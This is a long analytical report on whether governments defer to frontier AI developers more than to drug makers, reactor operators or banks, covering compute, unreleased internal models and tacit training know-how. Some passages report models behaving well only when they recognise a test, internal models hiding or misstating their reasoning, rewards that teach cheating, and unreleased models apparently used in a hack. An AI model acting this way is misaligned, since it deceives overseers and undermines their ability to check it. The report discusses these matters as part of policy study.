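# The expert authority of frontier AI developers, compared with firms in medicines, nuclear power, banking and cryptography

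## What expert authority is and how to compare it across industries

A person or organisation has expert authority when others accept its answer to a question because they believe it knows more about the question than they do. A patient grants this authority to a doctor by taking a pill because the doctor recommends it. A government grants it to a company when officials let the company's engineers settle a technical question that the officials could legally decide themselves. Every state that regulates complicated products does this to some degree.

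The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, may have an unusual amount of expert authority, meaning that governments defer to them on technical questions more than they defer to drug makers, reactor operators or banks. Testing this claim requires a definition that separates expertise from money and legal power, and a set of questions that apply to every industry.

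### Deference without force

Suppose a ministry is drafting a rule against AI systems that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. It asks a company whether its newest system could do this, and the company's engineers say it could not. The ministry has no laboratory to check the answer. The officials accept it without being forced to, and take no action against the system, because they believe the engineers know better.

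Changing one detail would make this a case of something other than expert authority. If the company had threatened to move its research centre abroad, the ministry would have given way to market power. If the company had paid for the minister's election campaign, the ministry would have given way to wealth. If a statute had made the company's certificate binding, the officials would have been obeying the law. And if the ministry's own scientists had run the tests and got the same result, they would have agreed with the company based on their own evidence.

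Definitions of authority differ on whether it can rest on persuasion. In *Liquid authority in global governance*, the international lawyer Krisch (2017) distinguishes authority as command, which works through binding orders, from authority as deference. Krisch follows the philosopher Hannah Arendt in separating authority from both force and persuasion. Someone who defers surrenders judgement and accepts an answer because of its source, whatever its content. Hall and Biersteker (2002), in *The emergence of private authority in the international system*, define authority more loosely as power that its subjects recognise as legitimate, whether their consent comes from persuasion, trust or apathy. Krisch's stricter definition is more useful for comparing industries because it distinguishes a regulator who has checked the data and come to agree with the company from one who never saw the data.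 In practice, officials presumably check some claims and defer on others.

Expertise also tends to come with other kinds of power. Calmettes and Pfister (2025), in *Constructing business authority in global governance*, begin with a January 1999 speech in which Kofi Annan, then secretary-general of the United Nations, announced a scheme to give business a larger part in the organisation's work. Annan said that without the private sector's "know-how and resources", many of the UN's objectives would remain out of reach. He was asking for both know-how, which is a ground for expert authority, and resources, which are a form of wealth. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, divide corporate power into direct influence such as lobbying, the leverage of a dominant market position, and the ability to shape what people want and how they see the company.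 A reputation for expertise can strengthen all three, so deference to a rich company is, by itself, weak evidence that anyone is deferring to its knowledge.

### How scholars came to treat companies as authorities

Private authority is authority in public affairs held by a body that is not a state. For most of the twentieth century, scholars of international relations looked for authority only in states. They saw that companies had money and influence, but thought the right to make rules belonged to governments. In *Private Authority and International Affairs*, Haufler, Porter and Cutler (1999) challenged this view by observing that firms were cooperating across borders to set standards of behaviour, for themselves and for others, in areas of commerce where governments were unwilling to act and international organisations were unable to.

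Hall and Biersteker extended the idea beyond business to religious movements, campaigning organisations and even mafias, and asked how states contribute to their own displacement. A government may delegate authority, enable it, or let it slip away. Its statements may also create authority. Hall and Biersteker argue that when leaders announce that global markets leave them no room for manoeuvre, they help to make the market authoritative. The same reasoning applies to AI. Srivastava and Bullock quote a French government commission that in 2024 described public power as "largely outmatched" in a privatised and fast-moving field. The commission meant this as a warning and may well have been right, but when an official body says the state cannot keep up, it also gives other officials a reason to ask the companies.

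Avant, Finnemore and Sell (2010), in *Who governs the globe?*, counted corporations among the bodies that actively govern world affairs, and defined authority as the ability to induce deference in others. They distinguished several grounds for authority, which Desentis (2019) sets out in reading notes on the work: holding an office, receiving a task from someone who holds one, specialised knowledge, moral principle, and a perceived capacity to get things done. AI companies can claim both specialised knowledge and perceived capacity, since they know how the systems work and are the ones who can make them. Avant and colleagues also warn that a body that gains a reputation for competence may receive further tasks it is not competent to do. Knowing how to train an AI system does not qualify a company to forecast unemployment or draft liability law, so it matters which question a government is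 deferring on.

Green (2014), in *Rethinking Private Authority*, a study of environmental cooperation, distinguishes authority that governments delegate to private bodies from authority that private bodies build on their own initiative, by devising rules that others choose to adopt. In the chapter *A Theory of Private Authority*, Green treats expertise as a main source of legitimacy in contemporary politics, and so of consent, because experts can offer benefits to those who follow them. Both routes are open to an AI company. A ministry might ask it to run the official safety tests, or it might publish its own testing policy and find that legislators copy it. Li describes something close to the second route in a case study of Google, which finds that large technology companies use their expertise to write their own view of what is technically feasible into formal regulations and standards.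 The study covers one very large firm, and it is uncertain how far its findings apply to younger AI companies.

Two objections to this literature bear on the comparison. Pinto (2013), reviewing the book that Avant and colleagues edited, suggested that expertise and the other grounds on their list confer only influence, which has much less reach than the authority of states. This is partly right, because a government can overrule any company on its territory, but deference concerns the cases where a government could do so and does not. Calmettes and Pfister argue that specialised knowledge does not automatically become authority, because others first have to recognise it as a legitimate reason to follow a profit-seeking firm, and companies put a great deal of effort into winning that recognition. A company's reputation for knowledge can therefore differ from what it actually knows, and officials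 respond to the reputation.

An older line of work focuses on the experts themselves. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and international policy, described "epistemic communities": networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Their members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Officials turn to these networks when they cannot work out the consequences of their choices or even what their own interests are, often after a shock. Most later research applied the idea to groups of scientists, which Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, regards as too narrow. Company engineers could in principle qualify too.

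Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would respond to findings that undermined their beliefs about cause and effect. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. In whaling, one of his examples, the scientists who studied whales, the managers of the industry and the environmental lobby were separate groups of people. The distinction is harder to apply to AI, where many of the scientists work for the industry. A safety researcher at an AI company may belong to an epistemic community in Haas's full sense while the employer is an interest group, and an official cannot easily tell whether the researcher is speaking as an expert or for the company.

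Haas also gives a reason to doubt that governments are really deferring to experts when they appear to. Some political scientists hold that leaders accept technical advice only when it serves goals they already have, and Haas acknowledges that officials sometimes consult experts to justify a decision or spread the blame for it. A government that wants a large AI industry for economic or military reasons will find it convenient to believe the industry's engineers.

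### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, inside a program that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To set the weights, the developer trains the model by running huge quantities of text and other data through the program, which predicts each next piece. After each batch, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Further training on graded answers and practical tasks then teaches the model to follow instructions. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so even the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

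Testers give the model exam-like problems and long tasks on a computer, and specialists try to provoke harmful output. The results depend on the tester's skill and computing budget, so a model may fail a dangerous task only because the test was weak. Testing by an outside body before the public release is called pre-deployment testing. What outsiders can do depends heavily on whether the developer releases the model's weights. A developer that keeps them closed holds them on machines it controls and lets others send in questions over the internet, and it can record, limit or cut off that access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware, study its inner workings and alter it. Even then, the developer usually keeps the training data and the record of failed attempts to itself.

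### The knowledge gap and regulatory capture

An information asymmetry exists when a firm knows more about its product than its regulator does. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) give the well-known AI example of OpenAI declining to disclose the size of its GPT-4 model, the hardware and computing power behind it, how it assembled the training data, or the training method. They conclude that closed models inherently prevent states from monitoring them. "Inherently" seems too strong, because a company can keep a file from the public and still have to show it to an inspector, as drug makers do. Secrecy keeps the state ignorant only if the state has no right to inspect or has nobody who can understand what it finds.

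This kind of asymmetry makes regulatory capture easier. A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. In the familiar form of capture, the industry offers officials well-paid jobs after government service or political support for their agency's budget. Some legal scholars use the term "cultural capture" for a form that needs no such offer. Officials who trained alongside the industry's engineers, read the same papers and admire the same people may come to share the industry's view of which problems are important and which solutions are sensible. Prestige adds to this, because few people enjoy looking ignorant in front of someone they consider brilliant.

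Haas's account of the civil service helps explain the mechanism, although he was writing about a different subject. He noted that the sympathies of professionals in government depend on their field, the length of their training and their personal views, as well as on the agency that employs them. This can make an official independent of a ministry's habits, but it can also bring an industry's habits into the ministry. Haas also observed that advisers narrow the choice when they rule out some options as unworkable, even though they don't make the decision themselves.

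Cultural capture is hard to prove because officials who have absorbed the industry's outlook will say much the same things as officials who have studied the evidence and found the industry right. The best available check is probably whether the regulator ever contradicts a firm on a technical point, and whether it has its own evidence when it does. Deference is not always capture. Officials who had no means of checking a firm's answer may still have done the right thing if the answer is correct and the public gains from the decision.

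### Five questions and one strong doubt

Five questions make it possible to set AI beside medicines, nuclear power, banking and cryptography.

1. Who can build the product? If universities or government laboratories can make one too, officials have somebody else to ask. For frontier models this is largely a matter of compute, the computing power that training and running them require, of which a few companies have far more than any university.
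2. Who holds the evidence about it, and can outsiders rerun the analysis? A regulator with only a summary of the test results has to trust whoever wrote it. With the raw data, or the model itself, the regulator can try to get a different answer.
3. Can the state compel disclosure? A company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, and officials who depend on its goodwill have a reason to keep on friendly terms.
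4. Where did the regulator's staff learn the subject? States have built up expertise of their own before. Haas reports that in 1983 scientists, engineers and computer specialists made up 15 per cent of the US government's white-collar workforce, against 6 per cent outside government. Where they trained, and where they hope to work next, affects how independent their judgement is.
5. Whom do legislators and ministers call as the expert? Hall and Biersteker, drawing on the philosopher R. B. Friedman, point out that authority requires some public way of identifying the people whose word counts. Hearings and advisory boards are where governments do this in the open.

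An invitation to testify is a visible but imperfect sign of recognition, since a committee may summon a chief executive to attack the company. The other questions concern possible causes, and several concern a regulator's independent capacity, meaning its ability to test a product, reanalyse data or model risks without relying on the firm's judgement. If the claim about AI is right, frontier developers should receive more deference than firms in the other industries, and their regulators should have less independent capacity.

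One objection to the claim is that every regulated firm knows its own product best. A drug maker has worked on its molecule for years before an official reads about it, and a bank knows its borrowers better than any supervisor does. If AI companies' standing rests only on this kind of knowledge, they are ordinary firms, whether or not governments regulate them yet, and their expertise needs no special explanation.

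The doubt is serious. Showing that AI companies have a different kind of knowledge advantage over governments could answer it, but more examples of that advantage will not. A firm may know more than its regulator about one product, while the regulator understands the science behind it, sees competing firms' files and can demand another trial. Or the firm may know more about the whole subject, so that the regulator cannot tell which trial to demand. The claim about AI requires this second kind of advantage, and requires it to be larger than in the other industries.

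## Computing power and unreleased models inside companies

Companies make nearly all of the notable AI models that appear each year. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, lists 95 from 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6 per cent) on their own, universities made one, and most of the other seven were collaborations between the two. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, picks the models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive. It also includes models that are not among the most capable, since a model can qualify through citations or historical importance. Industry's share of frontier models is presumably higher still, because those need the most compute.

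*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent by the early 2020s. The comparison excludes models that were notable only because many people used them, since companies have customers and universities mostly don't. The gap was wider among the largest language and image models. Of the 23 from 2022 with more than a billion parameters, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. The largest such model from an academic team ran on a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, and still used less than 1 per cent of the compute behind industry's largest.

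The same study gives some evidence that knowledge became less public as companies took over. In a random sample of 565 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, 94 presented a new model. About 81 per cent of the all-academic teams behind these models released their code, and a regression on the share of company authors implies a figure near 49 per cent for all-company teams. The sample of 94 papers is small, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Cost only partly explains the divide between academics and companies. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that much academic research never needed large machines, and that universities also lacked engineers who could run them.

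Companies have since become more secretive. Stanford HAI reports that 80 of the 95 models from 2025 came without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times of several of their largest models. But academics also have much better models to study. When Besiroglu and colleagues counted the NeurIPS papers about companies' open-weight models, they counted papers about BERT, a small Google language model from 2018. The open-weight models of 2026 are vastly more capable than BERT, though they trail the best closed models.

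### Repeating one training run on a public machine

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, up from roughly 100,000 two years earlier. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this money pays for answering customers' questions, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Both companies rent most of their hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71 per cent of the world's AI compute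 at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

Public researchers have far less computing power than the companies. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, mostly allocates time on existing government supercomputers and on cloud services that companies contribute, so the industry itself provides part of the public supply. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 for AI work. Germany's JUPITER, which the EU helped to fund, has about 24,000 of the same chips and is among the largest machines that academic researchers can apply to use.

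Suppose JUPITER repeated the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. This is the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate.

1. The run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or individual arithmetical operations.
2. Each of JUPITER's chips can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 24,000 of them can do 2.4 × 10¹⁹.
3. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster, JUPITER does 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
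4. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by 9.6 × 10¹⁸ gives about 52 million seconds, or 600 days.

JUPITER would need about 20 months for the run, with no other research projects using the machine. Epoch AI judges that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile. The run needs about 350 million H100-hours, which would cost about $700 million at an assumed rent of two dollars an hour.

The table applies the same method to other machines and to a run one-fifth the size. The company figures assume, unrealistically, that each company uses all its chips on a single model. The chip counts for OpenAI and SpaceXAI, xAI's successor, are median estimates from Epoch AI.

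| Who | H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 8 days | 2 days |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 24 days | 5 days |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 20 months | 4 months |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 7 years | 18 months |

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of those models were at the frontier, though Anthropic's largest may have used more. If JUPITER could repeat such a run in four months, European governments have enough chips for a model of that class. They could clear the machine's schedule, but they would still need to know what to run on it.

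The final training run is also only part of what a developer pays for. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments and other research, and Epoch AI put the projected figure for 2025 at about $9 billion. A public laboratory that repeated the final run would get the finished model but not the results of earlier attempts, which are a large part of what the company's engineers know.

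All of these sums depend on outside estimates. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that estimates of training compute can be off by as much as a factor of 30, and that researchers can't produce any estimate for half of the models, mostly the frontier ones. The companies know the true figures and could publish them quickly.

### What a paid interface leaves out

In 2025, developers most often released notable models through an API, a paid interface that lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive text back. Customers can learn a good deal this way about how a model behaves, but much less about why it behaves that way or what it could do without the developer's restrictions.

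A model may behave well only because it has recognised a test. Someone who holds the weights can investigate this by recording the very large number of intermediate values that the model computes as it processes a sentence, which never appear in the answer. They can look for a pattern that shows up in tests but not in ordinary use, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. A customer has only the text, including any reasoning the model writes before it answers, and that reasoning may be getting less reliable. In *Scoop*, an investigation for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) cites people familiar with the companies' internal debates who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it.

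Safeguards also make it hard for outsiders to measure what a model can do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate filters. When an outside tester asks for help with a cyberattack and gets a refusal, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards blocked it. The developer can test a version without the refusal training, or train the refusals away, and measure the model's ability directly. Sometimes the public version lacks the capability entirely. When OpenAI was preparing to release its Astra model in September 2026, it said that the strongest cybersecurity capabilities would at first go only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An ordinary customer who tested Astra's hacking ability at that stage would have been testing a weaker version than the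 one OpenAI had.

Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If the finished model misleads its users, the developer can run the same test on each checkpoint, find roughly when the behavior appeared, and look at what the model was learning at the time. Outsiders usually can't do this because they see only the finished model.

One measurement that depends on early versions is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before it learns to act as an assistant. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the (logarithmic) measure had been falling about seven times faster since about February 2026 than in 2022–2025.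 The public could see that new models were better, but had no way to see this trend until about nine months after it began. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own curve, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarks that AI companies rarely share such data. They have a commercial reason not to share it. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

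Training a model again with one thing changed is the most expensive experiment, but also the clearest way to establish a cause. If a developer suspects that a certain kind of reward teaches a model to cheat, it can train two models that differ only in that reward and compare them. At the scale of Grok 4, the second model would cost as much as the first, so even the richest companies have good reason to run the experiment on small models and extrapolate. These companies have an advantage because they train the large model anyway, and so find out whether the extrapolation was right.

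An open-weight model gives outsiders the first two of these abilities, but normally not the checkpoints. Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is an exception and comes with its checkpoints and training data. It is much smaller than frontier models, so some of what researchers learn from it may not apply to them.

### Models that stay inside

A developer also has models that nobody outside the company can use. Mills spoke to more than two dozen anonymous sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years.

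Unreleased models are not always large advances. In August 2026 Anthropic described a model it called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company reported a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than it had seen earlier that year. It had no plans to release Model 2 and said it routinely trains exploratory versions for its own use.

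As a result, outside researchers learn about new models late. An academic can't start studying a closed model until it is released, by which time the company's staff may have been working with it for months. The research then takes months more, and by the time a paper appears the company may well be using a successor. A minister who asks what AI can do now will get a more up-to-date answer from the developer than from published research. Mills reports that some staff at these companies are debating whether to keep their best models for internal use, which would make the delay permanent. The public would still bear some of the risk, since by Mills's account unreleased models were behind the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

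The companies have begun to give some outsiders access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal evidence about how far AI is speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose this, which has some value, but an official who reads the assessment can't check the reasoning and has to take METR's word for it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories, and says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would help a great deal,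 but only for as long as Anthropic chose to allow it.

### Which questions need a large cluster

People outside the companies can also learn important things about frontier models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The test gave direct evidence of a dangerous capability at a price any ministry could afford. Epoch AI also scores closed models that it doesn't own, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on its own index. Officials probably ask most often whether a model already on sale can do a particular harmful thing. A skilled team with a modest budget can get a useful answer to that question, though the answer will sometimes be in doubt because the model refuses the task.

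Studying a model's internals or removing its safeguards requires the weights and some servers to run them on, but not a data centre. Comparing checkpoints requires little more than the saved files, and checking how much compute a training run used requires the company's records. Outsiders cannot do these things because the company refuses to hand over the material. A law could change that without the state buying any chips. Ritchie notes that developers already have to report training compute to some regulators. An inspector could also do the work on the company's own machines, as a bank examiner works in the bank.

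A shorter list of questions requires a large cluster. One is whether a safety method that works on a small model still works at full size. Another is whether a particular training choice caused a large model's behaviour, when small-scale evidence doesn't settle it. The hardest for governments is what the next, larger model will be able to do, since they would want to know before anyone trains it. The best evidence on this comes from a long series of internal models and experiments, which a regulator could demand to see but could not reproduce. Here the developers' lead looks like more than a firm's ordinary advantage in knowing its own product, because the question concerns the whole technology's direction. Even so, public machines are closer to the frontier than one would expect from the spending figures. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a research machine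 with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips, which by the arithmetic above could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months.

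## Know-how gained by training large models

A government with enough chips to repeat a frontier training run would still need people who knew how to keep the run going. Part of what they know is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with first applying the idea to scientists. Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to know-how that had not reached them.

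### A laser that nobody could copy from paper

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and other laboratories set out to build their own. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later members of the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Four of the twelve transfers Collins traced involved a long-term move of staff.

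One obstacle was the length of an electrical lead. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to fire. Anyone who had been to a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode.

The inventors could not have listed every such detail, because they didn't know which details mattered. One builder had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. A British laboratory failed to machine its electrodes to the fine tolerances it thought necessary, while an American one successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

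Collins also found ordinary secrecy. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one admitted to telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The difference between secret and tacit knowledge matters to a regulator because a law can make a company hand over its files, but not knowledge that its engineers don't know how to put into words.

Tacit knowledge can become explicit over time. A later article on the laser gave scale drawings and part numbers, although the first laboratory to try building from it still phoned the authors to check the tolerances. *Replication after Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2026) studied psychologists who repeat earlier experiments, and found that repeating them makes researchers reflect on the skills an experiment depends on.

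### Three records of training runs

In a large training run, hundreds or thousands of chips work in step on one model, so a single broken chip can stop them all. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes a fully open model, reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 chips. The team kept four spare servers, swapped out broken ones and restarted from the latest checkpoint. Failures are much more frequent on larger clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites figures from Meta of one failure every 7.9 hours on average for a job on 1,024 chips, and one every 2.7 hours for a job on 16,000. Engineers who have only worked on small clusters have little practice at handling such frequent failures.

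Meta published an unusually full record of such a run. In late 2021 it began training OPT-175B, a model meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3, on 992 chips. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 servers over two months. In *OPT-175B*, Lockwood says the on-call engineers' logbook runs to 114 pages and estimates that the machine did useful training only 52 to 59 per cent of the time. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that the company released all of this material so that other researchers could build on the work.

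The loss, or prediction error, sometimes shot up and stayed there, which was a harder problem than broken hardware. The engineers found that they could recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Two other readings tended to go wrong at the same time, so the engineers used them to choose a checkpoint that was still healthy. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back. Much like the laser builders, the engineers had remedies that often worked but no settled theory of why.

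The BLOOM project trained a model of almost the same size on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, between March and July 2022. According to *BLOOM* (2022), one or two of the 384 chips failed each week, and the loss jumped only once, after which the model quickly recovered. BigScience (2022), the collaboration behind the model, put up a web page where anyone could follow the training live.

Before this smooth run, the team had spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter model whose loss kept diverging, an attempt that Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls a complete failure. The likely cause was the number format, float16, which cannot hold a value above 65,504, so even 256 times 256 overflows it. For the final run the team used bfloat16, which is less precise but has a far wider range. Engineers at Microsoft and Nvidia, which had trained a 530-billion-parameter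 model, had also recommended this, and Hugging Face thanks them for weeks of practical help. BLOOM is therefore good evidence that a public project could train a model of GPT-3's size, though it relied on company staff to do so.

By 2024 Meta had automated much of the work recorded in the OPT logbook. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the training of a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,000 chips. In one 54-day period the job stopped 466 times, about once every 2.8 hours. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 per cent of the other 419. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and the machine spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. The loss rarely spiked, and no one had to intervene to correct it.

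Lockwood's estimate for OPT and Meta's figure for Llama 3 were calculated differently, but the improvement is too large to be explained by the difference in method. Meta's engineers had built much of their skill into software. Some of it is public, including a recorder in the open-source PyTorch library that they used to find out why chips had stalled. Other developers learned quickly too. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a team that lost a lot of progress to restarts in one large run. A month later, the team trained a 123-billion-parameter model and lost less progress, mainly by saving checkpoints more often.

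### Choices that small tests do not settle

To choose the data for Llama 3, Meta trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used them to predict how a large model would perform. The final mixture was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in languages other than English. Meta still adjusted the mixture during the main run, adding mathematics and removing data that turned out to be poor.

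Some results from small models carried over well to much larger ones. The largest model in Meta's scaling experiments used less than a three-thousandth of the final run's compute. The team estimated from these experiments that the best model size for its compute budget was 402 billion parameters, and it built one with 405 billion. It also used the experiments, along with data from older, larger models, to forecast the final model's score on a set of science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

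Other results from small models didn't carry over to large ones. When Meta added extra mathematics problems at the end of an 8-billion-parameter model's training, the model's scores on two mathematics tests rose by 24 and 6.4 per cent. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the gain was negligible. The BLOOM team had tested most of its design choices on models of 1.3 billion parameters. Other researchers then found that models start to behave differently above about 6.7 billion parameters, and the team acknowledged that this cast doubt on its tests. Developers learn which small-model results to trust by training the large models, and an outsider would find this hard to learn from the final reports alone.

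Adding machines creates new problems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that when the team behind Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, went from 16 servers to 60, processing speed fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens (pieces of words) per second, presumably per chip. The team had to retune the system to recover the speed.

Data can also disrupt a training run in ways that are obvious only afterwards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, traces two early jumps in the loss to passages with almost no variety, such as one token repeated throughout. Duplicated documents made the loss dip 16 times in each phase of training, because the team had split its data into 16 blocks and the sorting method put the duplicates at roughly the same place in every block.

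Jumps in a model's loss during training often have no known cause and come with little warning. Google's PaLM model had about twenty, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes, and the engineers got past them by returning to a checkpoint and skipping some of the data. The gradient norm, which measures how strongly each batch of data pushes on the weights, gives little warning of a jump, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on open-source models of up to 375 billion parameters.

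### What recent reports disclose

*K2-Horizon* lists the length of each training run, the number of loss spikes, and the number of returns to an earlier checkpoint. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer StepFun, plots the loss step by step, without smoothing. The curve has one spike. The plot omits the first steps, where both of Mellum2's early jumps occurred, but it still shows far more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish about their largest models.

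Successful runs are also easier to publish than failed ones. A clean loss curve shows that a team succeeded, as the early laser papers did, but it may not help others to do the same. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), from a project at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, notes that developers have rarely released complete logbooks and cites the one for OPT-175B as an example of a release.

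The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes failure more openly than most. Arcee's model is made up of many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The first runs looked fine for a while, but then the model began to send its tokens to fewer and fewer experts, and the others stopped being useful. Several fixes helped for a time, but the problem returned. The team finally made several changes at once, including a method it had tried only briefly at very small scale and a stabilising term that it credited partly to the report on the Allen Institute's OLMo. A bug then set the weight of that term to zero, so the term was probably not what steadied the run.

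Arcee's experience shows that companies can gain know-how from open projects, but also that someone following a written recipe can't always tell whether it is working.

### How far behind the open models are

Other developers have not fallen further behind the leading companies, as they would have if the leaders' know-how were very hard to acquire. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared open-weight and closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two open-weight models AISI tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, come from Chinese developers.

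AISI used 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could do to ones that require ten years of experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI then found the closed models with similar scores and counted the months between release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

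The gap was larger on a harder test. AISI gave each model a simulated company network to break into, a task with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then, so its lag on this test was longer than the headline range. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer such networks, and because it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

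The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research found a similar lag of 5.7 months. Both figures cover only cybersecurity. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

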